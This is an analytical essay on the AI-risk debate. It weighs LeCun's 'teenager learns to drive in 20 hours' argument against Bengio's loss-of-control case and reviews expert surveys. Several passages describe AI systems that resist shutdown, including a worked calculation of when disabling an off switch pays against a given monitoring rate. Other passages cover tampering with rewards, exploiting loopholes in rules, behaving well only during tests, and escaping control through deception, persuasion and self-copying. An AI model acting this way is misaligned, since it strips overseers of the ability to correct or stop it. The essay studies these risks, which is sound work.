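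## 2022 to early 2026: the argument from how quickly people learn to drive

Brooks and Etzioni asked when machines would drive as well as people, a question that could be settled by building better cars. Yann LeCun asks how much practice machines need to reach that level, so answering his question would also require knowing how much practice those cars needed.

### From late cars to clever chatbots

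LeCun was making the comparison by early 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he asked how most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours when a self-driving car cannot learn to do it properly with millions of hours of simulated practice. He blamed the usual ways of training machines. In supervised learning, people label many examples and the machine learns to reproduce the labels. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries things and is scored on how well it did, but isn't shown what it should have done. He said both methods need far more examples than a person does, "and that's why we don't have self driving cars".

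That February, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compared the same 20 hours with the millions or billions of labelled examples that the best driving systems needed. In April, LeCun (2022) put the example of the teenager on a slide beside a chart of what babies learn in their first 14 months. His position paper from that year, whose abstract Benzon reposted in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, opens with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals.

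In 2022 the example of the teenager served mainly to explain why driverless cars were late. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and it became natural to ask whether such a machine was already as intelligent as a lawyer. LeCun used the same example to argue that it was not. He told Fridman in early 2024 that language models can pass the bar exam, "so they must be smart", but they can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year-old or clear the dinner table at the first attempt like any 10-year-old. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces much of the conversation.

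LeCun also used the argument to answer forecasts. On 13 March 2024 Elon Musk posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. LeCun answered "No", according to DailyAI. He wrote that if this were so, there would be AI systems that could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours, but there was still no fully autonomous, reliable self-driving even though "we (you)" had millions of hours of labelled data. The "you" was a dig at Tesla. His reply is incomplete, because Musk was talking about the following year and LeCun about the present. LeCun needed to add that an ability so plainly absent was unlikely to appear within a year. Musk's year had passed by the time LeCun repeated the argument at the summit in India in February 2026.

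LeCun did change the abilities he contrasted with learning to drive. In a lecture at the University of Washington in January 2024, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models were not good for. By April 2026, in *World Models* (2026) at Brown University, he counted mathematics among AI's abilities, asking why AI could write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but not learn to drive in 20 hours.

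That is a mark against his diagnosis, because he had offered a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail at long chains of reasoning. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

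*P*(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance. LeCun adds on his slide that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which he told Fridman was "a very strong assumption", and that none are corrected. A system that notices and corrects its wrong steps can make any number of them and still produce a correct answer, even one far longer than 100 tokens, such as an olympiad solution.

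LeCun replies in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that some of the newer systems are "no longer pure LLMs", because they generate many candidate answers and a separate network picks the best, which is a primitive kind of search. He may be right that this counts as a redesign. If so, his prediction covered only a type of system that developers were already moving away from, while people concerned about loss of control are worried about the systems that came next.

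### What a teenager can do after 20 hours

Twenty hours is a low estimate. According to a driving column in the British local paper Wokingham Today, learners need more than 40 hours of practice to pass the modern test, and California requires learners under 18 to log 50 hours of supervised driving before their road test. These higher figures barely weaken LeCun's argument, because even an hour of driving a day for five years adds up to only about 1,800 hours, a tiny fraction of the millions that the car companies have recorded.

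The word "learn" is a bigger problem for his comparison. According to the European Commission's *Lack of driving experience*, people master the handling of a vehicle in a few hours, but anticipating hazards takes years of practice. A teenager with 20 hours can steer, brake and park, but has barely begun to learn to anticipate hazards, the skill that prevents crashes. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Some of the difference comes from youthful recklessness, which more lessons wouldn't cure, but much of it comes from inexperience.

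LeCun therefore holds the two learners to different standards. He counts the teenager as having learned to drive on getting a licence, but the machine only once it is fully autonomous and reliable. Nobody would let a company put thousands of cars on the road that drove like 17-year-olds in their first week. It would be fairer to compare how many hours each needs to reach the same standard, whether that of a novice or of a good robotaxi. The person would very probably still learn faster, though by a smaller margin than the slogan suggests.

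The 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents* explains the delay much as Brooks had, by the gap between good average performance and the reliability that driving demands. Its example is reading handwritten digits, an easy task on which the top programs are about 99.9% accurate. A driver who made one decision a second with that success rate would make three or four mistakes an hour, and human drivers make serious mistakes less often than that.

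On this account the cars may have lacked nothing fundamental. They were short of several more nines of reliability, which are expensive to get and hard even to measure. The implications for risk are different too. If machines lack some basic kind of understanding, that lack should hold them back nearly everywhere. If they lack only reliability, they will do badly where one mistake is ruinous and may do well where they can keep trying. Breaking into a computer network is often a task of the latter kind, since an attacker can fail a hundred times and need only succeed once. (Escaping human control may be less forgiving, because a failed attempt could alert people.)

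### The seventeen years before the first lesson

The obvious objection to LeCun is that teenagers don't start from nothing. Before the first lesson, a 17-year-old has spent years watching objects fall, roll and collide, has crossed thousands of roads and has ridden in many cars. At 15 waking hours a day, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, which is about 5,000 times as long as 20 hours of lessons.

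LeCun raised this objection himself in 2022. He told Fridman that humans do use background knowledge, but asked how they acquire it. His usual example is a road beside a cliff. A new driver knows without trying it that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over. A reinforcement learning system with no model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to learn that this is a bad idea, and thousands more to learn how to avoid it. Babies learn most of this background knowledge by watching, without labels or rewards. Machines lack this prior learning, so he thinks the objection restates the problem without solving it.

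I think this is a good reply to anyone who says the teenager's speed is an illusion, but it changes what the 20 hours measure.

The teenager is adapting a general understanding of the world to a new task, while the car companies of 2022 were mostly building a driver from scratch. The contrast shows that a learner with a good foundation learns faster than one without, but not how quickly a machine with such a foundation would learn to drive, or how hard the foundation is to build.

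When LeCun gave *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) again at Harvard that March, he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a language model. His 2026 slides give nearly equal figures, 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the model. The training texts had grown, but the change came mostly from LeCun cutting his estimate for each fibre of the optic nerve from ten bytes a second to one. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview* had already noted that another estimate of the eye's bandwidth was a tenth of his, and that the real information content was probably far lower still.

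So the quantity of data no longer supports LeCun's argument much, though the kind of data might. People seldom write down that a cup pushed off a table will fall, because every reader already knows it, so a machine that learns only from text may miss many such facts. But V-JEPA 2, a video model that researchers at Meta built the way LeCun recommends, learned from a million hours of video, more than ten times the waking life of a 17-year-old. His alternative therefore also falls short of his own standard for how little experience a learner should need.

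### LeCun's proposed design

LeCun told Fridman that an intelligent system needs to understand the physical world, remember things over long periods, reason, and plan. He said language models could do these only in a very primitive way or not at all. In his position paper, he proposes a machine that would do all four. Its central part is the world model, which predicts the state that would follow if the machine took a given action.

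A driver has to anticipate what the other cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the trees. LeCun thinks earlier attempts to learn from video failed because they tried to predict details like the leaves. His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each stretch of video into a summary and learns to predict each summary from the one before, so it does not have to predict every detail. The training rewards summaries that contain as much information as possible while remaining predictable.

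The machine then acts in a cycle, which Meta AI described in 2022:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states, with a high score for bad ones.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the score, and the machine carries out the first action and starts again.

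A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Engineers have long used the same basic cycle, called model predictive control, to run industrial equipment. LeCun's version has the machine learn the world model, and stacks several such models so that it can plan at different scales. For example, a person going from New York to Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from the chair.

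The score has two parts. The task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal, and the guardrail objectives penalise anything unsafe along the way. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the predicted states, the machine looks for the actions that minimise

*T*(*s*ₙ) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(*s*ₙ)

where *T* is the task cost and *G* the guardrail cost. Take a car approaching a junction where another car may fail to stop, and suppose its engineers have set the penalty for a crash at 1,000. The figures are invented.

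| Plan | Cost of delay | Predicted chance of a crash | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Slow down | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Stop and wait | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The car slows down at a junction it has never been shown because it predicts the consequences itself. LeCun hopes this ability will let a machine cope with new situations as the teenager does.

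Much of this was still a plan. Meta AI said in 2022 that researchers had yet to define how to train several of the modules and that success was not guaranteed. Two years later LeCun told Fridman that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels, and that getting everything to work together would take at least a decade and probably much more. He has since become executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds systems of this kind, so his interest in the diagnosis is now commercial as well as scientific.

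### Would it be controllable?

LeCun claims that such a machine would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers make a language model behave by training it further on examples of good answers. This can cover the questions most people ask, but there are so many possible questions that somebody can always find one outside the training and get a bad answer. In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of the calculation that produces every action. The machine could not skip them when it met an unfamiliar request, because it has no other way of deciding what to do. He suggested to Fridman that one guardrail could be to obey humans, and another not to obey them when that would hurt other people. These are much like the rules in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which repeatedly have results that nobody intended.

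The table shows how that could happen. If the world model wrongly put the chance of a crash at 0.2% for keeping going, that plan would score 2 and the machine would choose it. It would make the same choice if the engineers had set the penalty for a crash at 100, because keeping going would again score 2, against 3.1 for slowing down. In both cases the machine does what its design requires. LeCun accepts that both errors are possible. He told Fridman that either the objective fails to reflect what people really want or the world model is inaccurate.

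LeCun calls the guardrails immutable, but only part of the cost module is fixed. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs and could learn to predict them badly. A rule such as "do not hurt people" also relies on the machine's learned summaries of the world. If those summaries don't represent a certain kind of harm, even a fixed rule against harm will not detect it. A planner that searches hard for the lowest-cost plan is well suited to finding these gaps, since a harmful plan that the guardrails fail to penalise will appear to have a low cost.

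LeCun's answer is that engineers will correct these mistakes as they go. Turbojets became safe through decades of adjustment rather than a mathematical proof, and he calls it ridiculous to think that getting AI slightly wrong would kill everyone. He is surely right about a car at a junction or a machine with the abilities of a cat. But engineers can take apart a failed engine and change its design, and the engine does nothing to prevent them. The dispute is about whether people could still correct a machine able to plan around its designers, and the turbojet analogy assumes that they could.

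He made another concession that sits awkwardly with his optimism. When people point out that language models are not controllable, he told Fridman, "they're right". He meant this as an argument for his own design, but companies have gone on building their agents out of language models. His case for safety by design covers machines that mostly don't exist yet, and on his 2024 view the machines that do exist lack it. (By October 2026 he was also defending safety measures for language models.)

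If LeCun's research succeeded, it would also weaken the driving rebuttal. He wants to give machines foresight, memory and long-range planning, and Bengio and colleagues list long-range planning among the abilities that loss of control would require. LeCun would welcome a machine that learned to drive in 20 hours as proof that his design worked, but it would leave him with only the guardrails as a reason not to worry.

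### What slow learning says about danger

LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. By that definition, a machine that needs millions of hours to learn to drive is not very intelligent, and his answer to Musk is correct. But a machine that learns slowly can still become formidable. LeCun often points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess, and it does so without learning anything during the game.

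Every teenager also has to learn to drive separately, while a company trains one system and copies it. If the training takes ten million hours, that is about 3,300 hours per car for a fleet of 3,000, far more than any teenager needs, but only ten hours per car for a fleet of a million. Slow learning makes the first capable machine expensive and late, but it has little effect on what later copies can do.

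How much inefficient learning delays the first machine depends on the task. Practice at driving is slow, and mistakes on real roads can kill people. In software and mathematics, a computer can often check the work automatically, so a system can practise millions of times without anyone getting hurt. LeCun himself says in his conversation with Manyika that developers can run a program or check a proof, and so have the system rate its own answers. An inefficient learner can therefore become very good at such tasks while remaining poor at driving, and the skills needed to break into computers are closer to programming than to driving.

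Sample efficiency matters most in situations that can't be practised, such as when people respond to an escaping system with countermeasures it has never encountered. The 20-hour argument is most useful to capability skeptics here. It supports the view that today's methods may not produce a system able to win a long and unfamiliar struggle against people, but it gives much less reason to doubt that they will produce one that can do serious damage with skills it has already practised.

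## 2023 to 2025: the case for loss of control, and studies of why experts disagree

In 2023 LeCun argued against the two people who had shared the Turing Award with him. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. Brooks had used the same range in 2019, taking it from Urmson's remarks about driverless cars.

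Yoshua Bengio changed his mind for much the same reason. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he wrote that most AI researchers, himself included, had thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. He already knew the arguments about losing control, but ChatGPT made him think the danger was much closer. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had read a number of books on the subject but had not taken it seriously until he started thinking about his children's future.

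By June 2023 both men were warning that AI could wipe out humanity, as Mannie (2023) reported for Global News. Driverless cars had little to do with these warnings. Human-level driving, one of Etzioni's canaries, had still not been achieved, but machines had become unexpectedly good with language.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Some critics replied by pointing to the failed predictions about self-driving cars. Others suspected that AI companies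 profit when the public overestimates their products. That suspicion is fair for a chief executive but fits Hinton poorly, because he had just resigned from Google.

### The debate in Toronto

On 22 June 2023 the two sides debated at Roy Thomson Hall whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell disagreed.

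The skeptics gave the same answer for different reasons. The table follows the summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (von Wendt, 2023). Von Wendt calls himself heavily biased towards Bengio's side.

| Question | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI that surpasses people possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes, though important elements are missing | No |
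| Could AI go rogue? | No, because people won't build AI that isn't safe | No, because AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Would it seek power? | No, people will make it docile | No, it has no will of its own |
| How likely is an existential catastrophe? | About as likely as an asteroid wiping people out | Negligible |

Most of Mitchell's case would fail if machines matched human abilities sooner than she expected, but LeCun's would not, because he claimed that people would keep control of such machines. The driverless-car rebuttal supports Mitchell's reasons much better than LeCun's.

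In his summary, von Wendt wrote that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio replied that this was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI, which he got from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. People on both sides often confuse the two probabilities.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64% to 36%, so by the organisers' rules the skeptics won. But the voting system had broken down at the end, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. A three-point change could easily reflect who replied. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the totals show only the net change. If 10% had switched to opposing the motion and 7% to supporting it, 17% would have changed their minds and the result would have been the same.

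### Bengio's argument

A month before the debate, Bengio had set out his reasoning in unusually explicit steps in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned, and read far more than anyone can.
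3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursued goals on its own.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably included human well-being.
5. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would.

He concludes only that someone could build a rogue AI once the principles of superintelligence are known, and his argument shows no more than that.

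The simplest way a rogue AI could arise is if someone built one on purpose. Bengio points out that people found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that a few people might one day ask a far more capable system to kill as many people as possible. Most of the dispute is about the harder case, in which nobody wants the harm. Bengio explains that case through dangerous subgoals, faulty aims and failing oversight.

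### Why many goals would favour staying switched on

A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is running, has plenty of resources and can influence its surroundings. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Bengio includes self-preservation and power over the environment among these intermediate goals, and lists persuasion, deception and hacking as ways to get that power.

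A calculation shows when the reason is strong enough to matter. Suppose a system gets 100 points for finishing a task, there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off first, and disabling the switch would take time and effort worth 2 points.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 90 points.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 98.

Suppose the designers take away 100 points whenever they catch the system tampering, and let *d* be the chance that they catch it. Tampering is then worth 98 − 100*d* points on average, compared with 90 for leaving the switch alone. The penalty therefore changes the system's choice only if monitoring is good enough to catch tampering more than 8% of the time.

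The calculation assumes a system that looks ahead, tries to maximize its total score and has a model of the world that includes its own off switch. A chess program fits only part of this description. It searches for winning moves but never resists being turned off, because its calculations cover only the board. Bengio wrote in 2023 that language models had little or no agency, but that developers could turn them into goal-driven systems, as early experiments with agents had already shown. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to worry about some kinds of AI much more than others.

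### Why the goals might be wrong

Even a self-protecting system might be tolerable if its final goal were harmless. Bengio's second idea is that misalignment can begin with the reward, because developers reward something they can measure as a proxy for what they really want. He compares this with a company told to maximise profit within the law. Profit is a decent proxy for useful goods and services, but companies also make it by polluting, forming monopolies and lobbying to change the law.

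A system could also tamper with its own reward. Bengio describes an experiment in which an animal can press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its brain, and keeps pressing until it starves, a behavior called wireheading. An AI system that found a way to set its own score would have reason to preserve itself and to stop anyone from taking that ability away.

Mitchell's objection about common sense has some force against Bengio's weaker examples, such as an AI that is asked to fix the climate and designs a virus that kills much of humanity because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. Bengio's example of addiction is more convincing, because people overeat even though they understand that hunger exists to keep them alive.

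In 2024 Bengio described the problem more generally. Developers give a system a goal *G* and an approximate description *S* of what it must not do. If the system can easily achieve *G* while respecting every reading of *S*, no problem arises. If *G* and *S* conflict, a system that searches for the best plan is likely to find one that satisfies *S* as written but not as intended.

More capable systems make this worse. Suppose that one in every 1,000 plans that obey the written rules violates their intent and scores better than any plan that respects it. A system that examines ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding such a loophole, while one that examines 10,000 is almost certain to. Testing the weaker system would reveal very little about the stronger one. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that *S* stays the same, since more capable systems might also help people write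 a better one.

### Why oversight might fail

Developers train many systems by having people score their answers. This works as long as the people can judge the answers. Someone who grades translations into Hungarian but can't read it will reward those that look confident and tidy, and a system trained on those grades will learn to produce them. The problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors is called scalable oversight.

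One skeptical reply is that checking is often easier than doing. A proof that takes years to find may take a computer only minutes to check, and people who cannot design a bridge can hire a second engineer to examine the first engineer's plans. Developers could similarly have one AI system check another. This helps a good deal when there is a clear test of correctness. Without one, as with advice on strategy, people have to trust the checker, which may have the same faults as the system it checks if both were trained in the same way.

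The number of actions also matters. Bengio notes that a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of one trained system, so people could read only a tiny part of what the copies do. If monitors catch 99% of harmful actions, they have only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 independent attempts. LeCun used the same arithmetic against long answers from language models, and in both cases it leaves out correction. The monitors have a 99% chance of catching the first attempt, and if people then shut the system down, it can't make any more. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be quite effective if people act on what they catch.

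### LeCun's replies

LeCun's best-known answer is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people have this wish because they evolved, and that AI did not evolve. At the Munk Debate he added that intelligence does not go with dominance even among people. Von Wendt replies in the discussion under his post that the cleverest species is in power even if the cleverest people are not.

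Bengio agrees with much of this. He warns against assuming that AI systems will have human instincts, and urges developers not to give them a survival instinct. But the coffee robot protects its off switch to complete its task, without any wish to dominate, so LeCun's point about evolution does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence. The guardrails in his proposed design are a better answer, provided they have no loopholes.

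He also told the Toronto audience that people would not build AI that wasn't safe. Bengio replies in his 2024 essay that safety and profit can diverge. He cites the fossil fuel companies and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and adds that developers easily persuade themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. The examples show that companies sometimes do great harm for money, but they are weaker evidence that companies would build something likely to kill their own staff and shareholders, unless the people in charge did not believe it would.

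A third reply was that good people would have better AI than bad people. Bengio's 2023 essay is open to this objection, since a rogue system would have to defeat people who had powerful AI of their own. He answered in 2024 that an attacker may have the advantage even when outnumbered. For example, someone can develop a biological weapon in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. This answer is weaker for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks.

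LeCun's analogy with jet engines remains his most important argument about control. People have made most technology safe by gradually correcting its faults, and this has worked for many faults in chatbots. It also seems likely that the first AI systems to attempt an escape would do it badly, and that people would learn something from those failures before a competent attempt.

LeCun's gradual approach would work if AI systems failed in small ways that people could see and survive before they failed in large ones. An aircraft engine behaves much the same on a test bench as in the air, so tests can reveal its faults. An AI system that could recognise a test might behave well during it and badly afterwards, and its designers would see no fault to fix. Bengio worries that a capable enough system would have reason to hide its small failures.

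### Which of the required abilities does driving need?

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, links nine abilities to loss of control. The last column here shows whether a machine would need each ability to drive.

| Ability | How it could help a system escape control | Does driving need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | Making and carrying out long plans with tools | Partly: drivers plan, but mostly over seconds or minutes |
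| Scheming | Evading oversight, including by deception | No |
| Theory of mind | Predicting what people believe and will do | Partly: drivers must guess what a pedestrian intends |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is, how people can modify it and where it is running | No: a car needs to know where it is on the road |
| Persuasion | Getting people to help or to stand aside | No |
| Copying itself and adapting | Surviving the loss of any one computer | No |
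| AI development | Improving itself or building more capable systems | No |
| Offensive cyber skill | Breaking into computers and disabling defences | No |
| General research | Inventing technologies that give it an advantage | Mostly no, though laboratory work needs hands |

Even the two partial overlaps are loose. A driver infers intentions from how people move, while a language model infers them from what people write, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other. If the driving rebuttal means that escape requires driving skill, it is wrong, as the list shows.

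A more careful skeptic would argue, as LeCun does, that driving tests the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, and that all nine abilities on the list might depend on this one. The list is not enough to refute this argument, because it does not cover how a system acquires the abilities. Testing the argument would require checking whether systems that cannot drive also do badly at unfamiliar tasks on computers.

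AI development, one of the nine, has a special place in Bengio's argument. He wrote in 2024 that a system need not match all human abilities to be dangerous, since one that matched the best AI researchers could develop the abilities it lacked. Its copies would greatly increase the number of researchers improving AI, and the improved systems would speed up the work further. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, found them divided on when such a process might begin and whether it could accelerate out of control. If it did, AI's poor driving would offer little reassurance, because a system could become a good AI researcher first and work on robotics afterwards.

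### Power stations, factories and repairs

A stronger skeptical argument, which doesn't assume AI is stupid, is that AI depends on people's physical work. AI systems run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People operate the power stations, make the chips, drive the lorries and replace whatever breaks. A system that got rid of those people would soon stop working. To take over for good, it would have to do all this work itself, which would mean mastering physical tasks in countless unfamiliar settings.

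Driving is clearly relevant here, because someone has to deliver the fuel and parts, and a machine that cannot drive in heavy snow probably cannot repair a power line in it either. Driving may even be one of the easier jobs, since roads have markings and rules, unlike a flooded substation.

One answer is that people could go on doing the work. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that a rogue AI with no robotic body could do great harm by manipulating people. It might not need to manipulate many, since engineers keep a power station running without asking what every customer does with the electricity, and plenty of people take instructions by email from employers they have never met. An AI whose goal was to keep running could leave the economy alone and rely on the work people already do.

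This answer works only while people do not know what is happening or cannot agree to stop it. Once they knew and agreed, they could cut the power. But if the same data centres also served hospitals and banks, cutting the power might do so much harm that people would still have lost control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. So an AI's dependence on people may prevent extinction but not loss of control.

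The other answer is that machines could take over the physical work later. Bengio concedes that robotics lags well behind other parts of AI, but expects an AGI with a robotics researcher's skills to speed up its progress. He adds that systems able to do all their physical work with robots would have a clear incentive to get rid of people, who might otherwise switch them off. A skeptic can fairly answer that even with better designs, factories take years to build and robots have to be tested in the real world, in real time.

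The physical-world objection therefore implies that people would have some time, and slow progress in driving is reasonable evidence that the time may be long. People who noticed the loss of control early could use the machines' dependence on them to regain control, but that dependence might be much less useful if the systems had already spent years gaining influence unnoticed.

### What the surveys found

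*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which range from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. These people may be famous partly because their views are extreme, so AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed ordinary researchers since 2016.

Its 2023 survey questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart. The median estimate was 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% when it covered any cause connected with AI. The broader event cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so the difference must come from the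 wording or from chance differences between the groups who answered. The wording probably matters because a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a way it could happen.

AI Impacts carried out the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median estimate had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

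Survey respondents also came to expect very capable AI sooner. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey, and by 2042 in the latest one. Those tasks include driving, so by Brooks's bound, cars that can drive anywhere would have to arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

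Yet when the survey asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. If machines could do every task, it is hard to see why they would need another 56 years to be able to do every job. AI Impacts' researchers do not know why the two answers differ so much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. The trend across surveys that used the same wording is more trustworthy than any single date.

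The results also depend on who answered the survey, and only about 10% did, down from 15% in 2023. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader of Grace (2024) suspected that researchers who are not worried about AI never open the survey. Nobody can rule this out. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance are about 760 people, or just under 4% of the addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. The true share among all the researchers contacted could be well below 51%, although it would be 4% only if everyone who did not answer put the chance below 10%. There may also be a bias the other way, since Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Some of them are very worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and considers that number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí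 bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026).

Survey results also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as any event that killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses. A series of cyberattacks could cause losses that large while people remained in full control of every system involved.

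### Why experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought 22 people from the two sides together to learn why they disagree, which a survey doesn't show. Its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project. The concerned group was made up of experts in the field, and the skeptical group was mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

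The participants read one another's arguments and discussed them at length, but neither group moved much. They then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

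The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics expected the worst effects to take much longer, which leaves open whether anything useful can be done about them now. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is better for explaining the dispute than for measuring how common each view is.

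Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and thought that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

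| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
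| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The figures in the first and fourth rows, 77% and 42%, add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the respondents thought both that AGI was too distant to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think that AI could do catastrophic harm without being AGI, a possibility that Brooks left out.

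Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety. Some 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (His abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which does not match.) He suggests that better explanations would help. They might, but worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety, so a lack of concern may cause the ignorance rather than the reverse. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a fellowship on AI risk. The forecasters in the other study heard the arguments in detail and stayed skeptical, which suggests that ignorance explains only part of the disagreement.

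### Four positions

Estimates of how soon AI will become very capable, and of how hard it will be to control, combine into four positions.

| | Very capable AI soon | Very capable AI late |
|---|---|---|
| **Control is hard** | Bengio, Hinton, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger | Stuart Russell, as of 2019 |
| **Control is manageable** | Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | LeCun, Mitchell |

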